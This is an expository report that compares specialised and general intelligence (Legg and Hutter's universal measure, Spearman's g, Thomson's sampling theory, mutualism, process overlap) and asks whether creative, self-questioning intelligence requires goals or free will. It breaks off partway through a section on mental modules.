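# Specialised and General Intelligence, and Whether Creative Self-Questioning Intelligence Requires Free Will

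## What the two questions ask

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, or learn many kinds of tasks, in many kinds of environments. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether people have one such capacity or a collection of separate skills, and AI researchers have taken up the same argument. An older, more philosophical dispute concerns the will. Some hold that a mind capable of new ideas and of questioning itself must have aims of its own and be free to change them. Others think that even very creative understanding could exist in something that wants nothing.

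Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Suppose a chemist's employer wants a battery that charges faster. After some months of testing additives, the chemist notices that the cells all fail in the same odd way, decides that the failure is more worth understanding than charging speed, and drops the assigned project to study it.

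The chemist differs from Deep Blue in two ways that are easily confused. One is breadth, since the chemist can also cook, argue about politics and find the way home. The other is will, since the chemist has put aside someone else's aim and taken up another. Neither obviously implies the other. We can imagine a machine that answers questions in every science and never cares which question comes next. It is harder, but still possible, to imagine a program that knows only chess, comes to find winning dull and starts steering for elegant draws. Perhaps neither could exist, but both descriptions make sense, which is enough to show that breadth and will are separate questions.

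### Breadth

Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version pictures an agent, π, that sends actions to an environment, μ, and receives observations and a reward in return. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in an environment, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

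Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to count for little, and everywhere else Deep Blue earns next to nothing. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, picks the most promising one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. (Nobody can work out the exact scores, because no program can compute K. The ranking rests on reasoning about the formula.)

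The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also tie generality to the range of goals and environments, but they doubt that any one way of weighting them is best. They add that people are less general than they like to think, because most human plans would fail at once on the deep-sea floor or in interstellar space. On either view, generality comes in degrees. A specialised system, such as Deep Blue, is near the low end because it performs well on a few tasks but cannot transfer that ability to others.

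All this describes performance and leaves open what produces it. A mind with one all-purpose capacity and a mind with a thousand separate skills might, in principle, pass the same tests. They would differ in how easily one ability could be present without the others. If performance depends mostly on a single capacity, brilliance in one field alongside helplessness in the rest should be rare, and each case needs a special explanation. If the skills are separate, such cases need much less explanation, but we then have to explain why abilities so often go together in ordinary people.

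### Goals, actions and agency

"Will" is hard to define, so it helps to start with a simpler idea, goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring them about. *The Scientist AI*, a paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at the AI safety organisation LawZero, describes this as a broken symmetry, in which a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine, for example, favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that labels inputs such as photographs of cats and dogs, has no goal in this sense if its training rewards it only for giving the correct label a high probability. If the training instead penalises a missed cat twice as heavily as a missed dog, the classifier has a preference, though this does not imply that it feels anything.

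Agency is goal-directed control over the world, and it requires goals, available actions, and enough intelligence to connect them. A driverless taxi has all three. The passenger names a destination, and the vehicle picks the route and brakes for a child in the road. If any of the three is missing, little agency remains. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that a brilliant system with strong goals but no available actions cannot affect anything, and that one with many actions but no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another.

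Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, split it into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They place the larva of a sponge near the low end. It has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it can swim towards light and find a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also counts as an agent, though it ranks low.

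Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the achievement of goals, so on their account a thing with no goals has no measurable intelligence. They concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. Fornasiere and colleagues instead define intelligence by learning, memory and inference, without mentioning goals. Anyone who adopts one of these definitions has therefore partly answered the question about will, perhaps without noticing, before looking at any evidence.

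Even Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to have goals but doesn't require it to choose them. In their scheme, the environment provides rewards, and the agent's one built-in goal is to collect as many as it can. Whoever designs the environment decides what the agent must do to earn them, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

### Insight and self-questioning

Insight is a new way of seeing a problem that makes its solution apparent, often suddenly. In a well-known puzzle, a chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. The solver may try arrangements for a long time before noticing that the missing corners were the same colour. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the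 other, so no arrangement can work. The solver now describes the board by its colours instead of its shapes, but has learned no new fact about it.

Self-questioning covers three abilities that people tend to lump together in everyday speech. The simplest is checking one's own work, as when a pupil adds up a column of figures a second time, from the bottom. The second is reporting one's own mental states. A witness who tells the court that the car was probably blue, "but I'm not certain", describes a state of belief as well as a car. The third is revising an aim, as the chemist with the failing batteries did in dropping the project.

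There is no reason to assume that these abilities arrive together. Chai and Railton count self-monitoring among an agent's basic capacities but reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents. They also say that people form and change their end goals as well as the steps towards them, while current AI agents mostly take their end goals from the humans who operate them and have latitude only over sub-goals and plans. They regard this limit as a feature of current systems, and their idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside.

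So the claim that creative, self-questioning intelligence requires a will could mean several things, some much stronger than others. A weaker version is that nobody checks a sum without some interest in getting it right. A much stronger version is that nobody could see the point about the colours on the chessboard without also being able to abandon the puzzle for a better one.

### Free will in outline

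Free will is the power to choose one's actions and aims. Philosophers disagree about what the power takes, and three accounts matter here.

- The libertarian account (unconnected with the political doctrine) holds that a choice is free only if prior causes did not fix it.
- The compatibilist account holds that people choose freely when they act on their own reasons, even if prior causes determined the reasons and the choice.
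- The functional account holds that anything has free will if it has goals, has options to choose between, and has control over what it does.

Different accounts of free will raise different questions about the chemist's decision to switch projects. A libertarian asks whether the chemist could have stayed with the additives if everything up to that morning had been exactly the same. A compatibilist asks whether the chemist left out of considered interest in the failures, or because of a threat or a compulsion. On the functional account in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the question is whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat the chemist as an agent whose beliefs and desires made the difference to what happened. This account is close to compatibilism because it does not require a break in the chain of physical causes. Some sceptics think that nobody has ever had free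 will and that a considered choice is no more under our control than a reflex.

List's conditions require neither biology nor consciousness, so a machine could in principle meet them. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions. The conditions also don't require an agent to change its goals, so a system might meet all three while only ever pursuing the goal its operator gave it.

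### The word "savant"

Discussions of human or artificial minds with uneven abilities often borrow the medical term "idiot savant", which has an unpleasant history. It combines "idiot", then an accepted clinical category, with the French word for a learned person. The earliest use known to Straus (2014, *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*) is by Edouard Séguin, a French physician who had emigrated to the United States. Séguin used the term in a New York lecture in October 1869, printed the following year, and described the savant's skill as the "useless protrusion of a single faculty".

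For decades the research literature credited the term "idiot savant" to the English physician John Langdon Down, who described ten such patients in an 1887 lecture. Treffert (2013) repeats this in *Savant Syndrome*, although the autism researcher Michelle Dawson (2012) had traced the term to Séguin in *The idiot savant story*. Treffert accepted the correction in 2017, in Scientific American's *Could Someone with Autism Be a Superstar Surgeon?* Treffert also says "idiot" was once the clinical term for a person with an IQ below 25, but that must be a later reading, since IQ dates only from 1912.

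In 1988 Treffert argued for dropping the term as pejorative and proposed "savant syndrome" instead, which has largely caught on. It means an extraordinary skill in a person who also has a marked cognitive or developmental disability. Some object to this phrase too. Straus thinks it still turns a natural human variation into a diagnosis, and that most of the people it describes are simply autistic people who are good at things. On this view, their skill comes from their autism rather than compensating for it.

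This report nonetheless uses the term "savant syndrome", because the research is published under that name, but applies it only to people. For machines, it uses "savant-like system" to mean an artificial system that far exceeds people in some abilities and falls far below them in others. The term is adapted from the philosopher Susan Schneider's phrase "savant system", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. The "-like" limits the comparison to the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, because a program with gaps in its abilities does not have a disability.

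### The four combinations

Breadth and will give four combinations. In the table, "will" has its thinnest meaning, goal-directedness.

| | Without goals | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins | Deep Blue, which plays to win at chess |
| General | Scientist AI, a proposed system | A human being |

Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. DeepMind also built AlphaZero, which, like Deep Blue, plays chess. It reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and found entirely novel moves. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. They still set its goal in each game, and that goal did not change, so AlphaZero produced new ideas without forming new aims.

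Humans are in the same cell as the AI agents that now write software or carry out other long tasks for their users. These agents belong in the lower row to varying degrees, and savant-like systems in particular fall between the rows.

No one has finished building a system that fits the remaining cell. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to predict and explain the world without goals of its own. The nearest existing system may be a language model trained only to predict human text. Fornasiere and colleagues do not count such a model as goal-directed, but they warn that further training, or the software around it, can easily make it so.

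If we define "will" more strictly, as requiring the power to revise one's own aims, then Deep Blue, AlphaZero and most present AI agents move to the left-hand column of the table, because people set their end goals. Human beings stay where they are. The only example left in the cell for narrow systems with a will is the imaginary chess program that grew tired of winning.

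## The case that general intelligence is one capacity

Pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in the others, even though time spent studying one leaves less for the rest. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman measured how strong this tendency was among the boys at a small preparatory school.

Spearman used correlations, which run from 1 (two rankings of people agree perfectly) through 0 (they are unrelated) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). Marks in classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French and 0.70 with marks in mathematics. Rankings of the boys' musical ability and of how finely they could tell two notes apart also correlated positively with schoolwork. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling notes apart (0.40), the lowest correlation of all.

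Psychologists call it a positive manifold when scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe it as one of the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences. The best musician in Spearman's school was far from the top in schoolwork, but Spearman did not think this contradicted the finding. A correlation describes a tendency, and one of 0.5 or 0.6 allows many exceptions.

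### One factor behind four tests

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on something common to all of them and on something peculiar to itself. In modern notation, a person's score on test i is

$$z_i=\lambda_i\,g+e_i$$

Here z is the score, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. g is the person's standing on the common factor, on the same scale, and λ is the test's loading, or how heavily the test depends on g. e is everything else that affects the score, including luck on the day and any knack that helps with this test alone. If the e's of different tests are uncorrelated with one another and with g, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

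Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for picture puzzles and 0.5 for remembering strings of digits. The correlations must then be:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.30 |

A psychologist sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. Vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with puzzles, multiplied together, contain vocabulary's loading twice and the other two loadings once each. Dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles removes those two:

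$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.48}{0.42}}=\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$$

Three tests are enough for this calculation, but they don't put the model at much risk, because three loadings can usually be found to fit three correlations. Four tests give six correlations, which four loadings may well fail to fit. To check, split the tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations, then do the same with a different pairing. Each product should contain all four loadings once, so the two should be equal. The gap between them is the tetrad difference, which here is

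$$0.56\times0.30-0.48\times0.35=0.168-0.168=0$$

A positive manifold doesn't guarantee this result. If arithmetic and digit memory, which both involve numbers, correlated at 0.55 instead of 0.35, every correlation would still be positive, but the tetrad difference would be −0.096 and one factor would no longer account for the correlations.

Spearman found a real case of this in Latin and French exercises. The two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than with the two French ones, and vice versa. He estimated that 26 per cent of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. He concluded that the common factor accounts for the correlations only when the tests are reasonably unlike each other.

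### From one factor to a hierarchy

Later psychologists kept g but put other factors beneath it. The American psychologist John Carroll published the most influential version in 1993, after surveying more than 460 data sets. In Carroll's hierarchy, narrow abilities such as spelling are at the bottom, a few broad ones such as memory are in the middle, and g is at the top. In the example, a broad ability with numbers would account for the extra link between arithmetic and digit memory, and would itself depend partly on g. According to Burkart and colleagues, psychologists came to accept g so widely mainly because of Carroll's survey.

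According to Burkart and colleagues, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in test performance, that is, of the differences between people's scores. (In the four-test example, the figure is the average of the squared loadings, or 43.5 per cent.) *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, a genetic study with a much larger sample of 76,783 UK Biobank volunteers, found a similar figure of 38.9 per cent across four short tests. So even on the evidence most favourable to g, it explains less than half of the variance.

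Psychologists can measure almost the same g with different sets of tests. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 42 tests over about a week to 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or those twins' relatives and spouses. The tests came from three batteries designed by different teams. One emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasised patterns and shapes, and the third was the Wechsler scale, the best-known IQ test. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

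That is about as close as such results get, and *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries. But these correlations are between idealised factors, from which the statistical model has removed measurement error and the peculiarities of each test. Actual IQ scores agree less well. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* found correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 between longer and shorter ways of computing an IQ from the same battery. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* warns that a handful of tests, or tests that are too alike, often measure g poorly and exaggerate its importance.

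Johnson and colleagues also found that some of the abilities g leaves out, such as memory span and ease with numbers, showed up again from one battery to the next, so what remains after g isn't just noise. The tests varied widely in how much they depended on g. Working out how people in a family tree are related had a loading of 0.85, while tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31.

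g predicts school achievement, job performance, health and survival. Burkart and colleagues report that it does so better than specific abilities do. This is good evidence for one capacity, because if skills were separate, we might expect the skill most relevant to a job to best predict success in it. Sometimes it does, and researchers still argue about how often. The predictions are also imprecise. A test that correlated 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, for example, would account for 9 per cent of the differences in those ratings.

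### Statistical g and causal g

Statistical g is the single factor that summarises a positive manifold. Causal g would be a capacity in the mind or brain that produces the manifold. The evidence above strongly supports statistical g, but does it show that causal g exists?

If a surveyor scores every house in a city on its roof, wiring, kitchen and windows, the scores will correlate, because owners with money to spend tend to look after everything. Factor analysis will yield a general factor of house quality. A second surveyor who scores the plumbing, floors and insulation will get a factor that ranks the houses in much the same order, and both factors will predict the sale price. Yet no part of a house produces its general quality, which comes from the owner's money.

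General house quality meets the same criteria as statistical g. It is stable across different sets of measurements and predicts something people care about. A tetrad difference of zero wouldn't settle whether intelligence is one capacity either. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that mental tests can produce the same pattern when each draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests have some of those abilities in common.

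*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most of psychologists' statistical models treat g as a real attribute of people that causes their test scores, when it could instead be a consequence of the scores. Spearman was more careful in 1904, attributing the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and leaving its nature to later research. More than a century later, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* still describes the cause as a mystery.

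Statistical g also differs from general intelligence because, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, it is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one mind is. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, however versatile each person was. The same caution applies to the general factors researchers have extracted from AI models' scores.

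To support causal g, researchers need a plausible candidate for the capacity and, ideally, a way to test whether changing it changes performance on all kinds of tasks. A leading candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Its average correlation with g is 0.72, according to Burkart and colleagues. Training it has sometimes raised people's intelligence scores, but not every method works, and people may just be learning better strategies for the tests. Brain size and the thickness of the cortex are also related to g. However, nobody has traced g to one part of the brain, and it looks more like a property of the whole system. That counts against an intelligence organ, but a single capacity could still depend on the whole brain, much as stamina depends on the heart, lungs and muscles.

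### Evidence from other species

Animals make better subjects for this kind of experiment. Burkart and colleagues review dozens of studies, most of them on mice. In a typical set of tasks, each mouse learns which sound precedes a shock, finds food by smell and remembers its way through mazes, some in water. In the review's largest mouse sample, of 241 animals, g explained 38 per cent of the variance. Mice with a high g also did better on tests of reasoning, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item stood for.

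One of these studies comes closest to testing causal g. Researchers gave 29 mice long training in working memory and attention, and the mice then performed better on the general set of learning tasks. Most of the gain came through selective attention, the ability to ignore distractions, and the gain shrank when the training demanded less attention. So a change to one underlying process affected several kinds of learning, as we would expect if g is causal. But the study was small, and a process that helps with many tasks may be only one ingredient of general intelligence.

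The results for other animals are less consistent:

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mice | 6, plus control tasks | No g; the first factor explained 19.4% of the variance |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | g explained 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors, no clear g |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | g, with a heritability of about 53% |
| 68 border collies | 6 | g explained 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | g explained 34% |

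The two chimpanzee studies used versions of the same battery. The one that found no clear g in chimpanzees also found no clear g in 105 two-year-old children. Either small children lack the g that appears reliably in older people, or this battery, which includes social tasks that human intelligence tests usually leave out, is poor at detecting it. The other study's results held up when the researchers retested 86 of the 99 chimpanzees two years later.

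Burkart and colleagues also compared species. Across 62 primate species, those that innovated more also tended to use more tools and learn more from each other, and a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variance. We would expect weaker correlations if each species had evolved separate abilities for separate problems. But bigger-brained species could be better at all these things because many separate systems grew together.

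Some of the replies to the review disputed the inference from a statistical factor to a mental capacity. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so nothing about how minds work or evolved follows from it. The title of Arden and Zietsch's *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017) makes much the same point, and Arden had co-written the border collie study. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, add that the factor methods common in animal research can mislead when researchers misapply them.

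These criticisms are logically correct, but the findings still have some value. Mice have no schooling, so a positive manifold in mice makes it less likely that human g is only a by-product of education. The animal results don't show whether the manifold comes from one process or from several that develop together.

### Generality as a single number

Researchers can also study general intelligence mathematically, by defining it and asking what would maximise it, instead of starting with differences between individuals' test scores. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's expected rewards in every computable environment. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so environments with shorter descriptions count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight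 of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 58 when k is 5. The facts alone don't rule out 58, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on a preference for simplicity. The weights are meant to reward agents, on average, for having that preference.

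The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones a higher probability, discards those that don't fit what it has observed, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward over the whole future. AIXI would use this one procedure for chess, weather forecasting and courtship. It is the best reason to think that a single capacity could, in principle, cover everything.

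No finite mind can be AIXI, though. Even if a program could compute K, working through all possible futures would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to approximate the definition even to turn it into a practical test.

A high score also doesn't require a single capacity. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the total weight. Each environment can give only a limited total reward, so rewards after some very distant date add almost nothing to the score. A gigantic but finite table listing what AIXI would do after every possible history up to that date could therefore get as close to the maximum score as we like. Nobody could build such a table, but it would achieve that score using only a list of answers, with no general ability.

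The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "chess", chess would be among the simplest environments, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter reply, fairly, that the differences are small for any reasonable choice of language, but someone still has to decide which languages are reasonable.

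Legg and Hutter are unsure that people would do well. Much of the human brain is set up to process information from our eyes, ears and other senses, which makes it "quite specialised". They suspect that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

### Brains as Turing machines

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a different argument, based on computation, in December 2025. He was replying to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

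A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited paper tape for its notes. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run. Hassabis argued that brains and the large AI models behind today's chatbots are approximate Turing machines. In theory, a general system of this sort is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

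Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. The reason is the "no free lunch" theorem: no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do worse on others. He still finds human generality remarkable, because our brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess and built the Boeing 747.

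The claim about running programs is sound, because anyone with enough patience, paper and pencils can carry out any algorithm by hand, one step at a time. A cat can't do this, even with unlimited time. In this sense, human thought isn't limited to a fixed list of subjects, as a mind made only of isolated, single-purpose skills would be.

Learning is harder than running programs, and the claim is too strong for learning if we take it literally. Suppose a learner is a program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. We can write a second program that runs the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting string is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong. The same method defeats any learner that is a program, however much time and memory it has. Such strings are contrived, and Hassabis could reply that general intelligence only has to cope with a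 very wide range of problems. That seems right, but the argument then has to rest on what people have actually learned to do rather than on Turing machines.

Universality is also much too common to be what makes a mind general. An old home computer is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense as a brain, since it could run any program with enough extra memory, but it can't learn French. Hassabis evidently doesn't think universality is enough either. The Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that Hassabis regards high scores on today's standard AI tests as progress on narrow tasks, and reserves "general" for systems with the full cognitive range of the human brain and the ability to think originally. In February 2026, Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 could work out, without hints, what Einstein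 published in 1905.

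## The case that general intelligence is a bundle of skills

Anyone who thinks the mind is a bundle of separate skills has to explain why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Spearman explained this by a single common factor. Thomson used dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) to show that such correlations don't require one.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson and some students threw 145 dice 36 times. Each throw represented one boy, and his mark in each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a different selection of dice. Most of the dice counted towards only one test. The other 36 each counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so no die counted towards all ten.

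Two tests correlate if they have dice in common. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in both, so the expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244. Thomson then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, on which a perfect result was 1. The average result for the dice tests was 1.04, as the formula corrects for sampling error and can give values above 1. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a different set of tests that did have a general factor, which was 19 dice common to all of them. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson reckoned that even testing 1,000 boys would not be enough to tell them apart.

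Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, but later versions of the theory left them to chance. Suppose the mind contains N independent elementary processes, all equally important, and each test draws at random on some share p of them. Two tests will have about p₁p₂N processes in common, so by the same rule as for the dice, their correlation is on average

$$r_{12}=\frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N\times p_2N}}=\sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

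Suppose there are 1,000 processes, of which vocabulary uses 640, arithmetic 490, picture puzzles 360 and remembering digits 250. Vocabulary and arithmetic have about 314 processes in common, which gives a correlation of 0.56. The other five correlations are 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. A single factor produced exactly the same six correlations in the earlier four-test example, and the tetrad differences are again zero. Yet only about 28 of the 1,000 processes are used in all four tests, and a few more tests would bring that number close to zero.

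The square roots of the shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the same as the loadings on g in the earlier example. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, therefore argues that Thomson's theory is Spearman's theory restated. On this view, the zero tetrads come from the shares and not from chance, and each elementary process is a small piece of general ability. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among hundreds of processes and combine the results.

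Tredoux is right about the algebra, and the missing explanation is a weakness. But it still matters whether one thing in the mind contributes to every task, and Thomson's scheme doesn't require any such thing.

The theory gives less support to the idea of separate faculties. It implies the same correlations as Spearman's model, so it gives no reason to expect more people with very uneven scores. Under the theory, damage to a few hundred random processes would lower all four scores, but real brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g, made this objection and added that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, although a narrow test should use few processes.

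### Skills that help each other grow

A lake with clear water may also have more fish and more kinds of plants. An ecologist who measured many lakes could extract a general factor of lake quality, but that factor need not come from any one substance. Clear water lets light reach the plants, and the plants help keep the water clear.

This comparison comes from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, who think that mental skills also help each other grow. A better memory makes it easier for a child to develop good strategies, for example, and good strategies make the memory more efficient. They call this mutualism. In their model, skill i grows at the rate

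$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\frac{x_jx_i}{K_i}$$

Here x is the level of the skill, a controls how fast it grows, and K is the limit it would reach without help. M says how much skill j helps skill i. Growth stops when

$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j$$

In other words, each skill ends up at its own limit plus some help from the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. They drew every limit independently, with an average of 3, and set every M to 0.05. The final skill levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well, although the model contains no such factor.

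If a child has the average limit of 3 in every skill, each skill ends up at 12. If the limit for memory alone is 4, memory ends up at about 13.1 and each of the other 15 skills at about 12.2. A higher limit in one skill therefore raises the others a little. Two people can also reach the same overall level for different reasons, one through memory and the other through language.

The results still hold when a few of the links are negative, meaning that one skill hinders another. If the links are stronger within four groups of skills than between them, the model also produces a hierarchy like Carroll's, with broad abilities under g.

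Mutualism would also explain the old finding that test scores from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, since a very young child's skills have had little time to affect one another. Another possible explanation is that tests for babies measure different things from later tests. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three, when under mutualism it should still be forming. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reports that a published reply disputes Gignac's main premise.

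### Overlapping processes

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) returns to Thomson's idea of overlap but is more specific about what overlaps. It distinguishes executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind, from processes that handle one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Many different tests use executive processes, so scores on all of them correlate. Tests with similar material also share the processes that handle it, which is why similar tests form clusters (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

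In this theory, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle about rotating shapes needs both spatial and executive processes. If a person's spatial processes would succeed 95 per cent of the time and their executive processes 40 per cent of the time, they solve the puzzle with probability 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 0.40. Weak control of attention, which is an executive process, limits performance on many kinds of tests, much as a weak general ability would.

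This makes the theory sound like causal g under another name. Kovacs and Conway reply that there are several executive processes and that no single one is involved in every item on every test. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. Similarly, a share index summarises many companies' share prices without causing any of them.

The reply would be stronger if the theory listed the processes, but Conway, Kovacs and colleagues admit in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that it doesn't yet. They also used three earlier data sets to compare a simulation of the theory with an established model of executive functions, and the two didn't match. They attribute this largely to problems with the earlier studies' methods. They may be right, but those data still don't clearly support the theory.

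### Telling the theories apart

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that all three theories accept some form of statistical g and deny causal g. All three also produce a positive manifold, so that result can't be used to judge between them. Some versions of mutualism even imply the same correlations as a one-factor model. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that future work look at the geometry of the data instead. With one factor, people's expected scores on several tests would lie along a line, but with thousands of processes they could fall anywhere.

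Evidence from brain damage is more informative. Some patients lose verbal abilities and keep spatial ones, while others show the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that if a single ability determined performance on both kinds of test, damage could not ruin performance on only one. A defender of causal g can answer that every test also needs specific abilities, and that the damage affected those. This answer fits the evidence, but it means that the general ability explains less of test performance.

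Jensen held a different version of causal g, in which g is a property that affects every ability, such as the speed of mental operations, rather than an ability itself. On this view, a patient could lose one ability without any change in g. The property is hard to identify. One promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter, accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variance in g.

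Changes in test scores over time are also hard to explain by a single ability. Scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only two or three points in half a century. An improvement in one general ability should have raised them all. Some defenders of g reply that the rise is unrelated to g, but others dispute this.

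The best test would be to train one skill in young children and follow their other skills for several years. If mutualism is right, the gains should slowly spread to other skills. If Thomson was right, they should appear immediately, but only in tests that use the trained processes. If g is causal, training a specific skill should do little for unrelated ones unless it changes g itself. According to van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, the transfer observed in cognitive development is often weak and limited to related abilities. This is consistent with mutualism, which needs only weak links between abilities. The earlier mouse experiment, in which attention training improved several kinds of learning, fits process overlap about as well as it fits causal g.

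### Modules

Some theories divide the mind more sharply. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems with little access to what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines in an optical illusion can go on looking unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. Fodor did not extend this to reasoning in general, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other.

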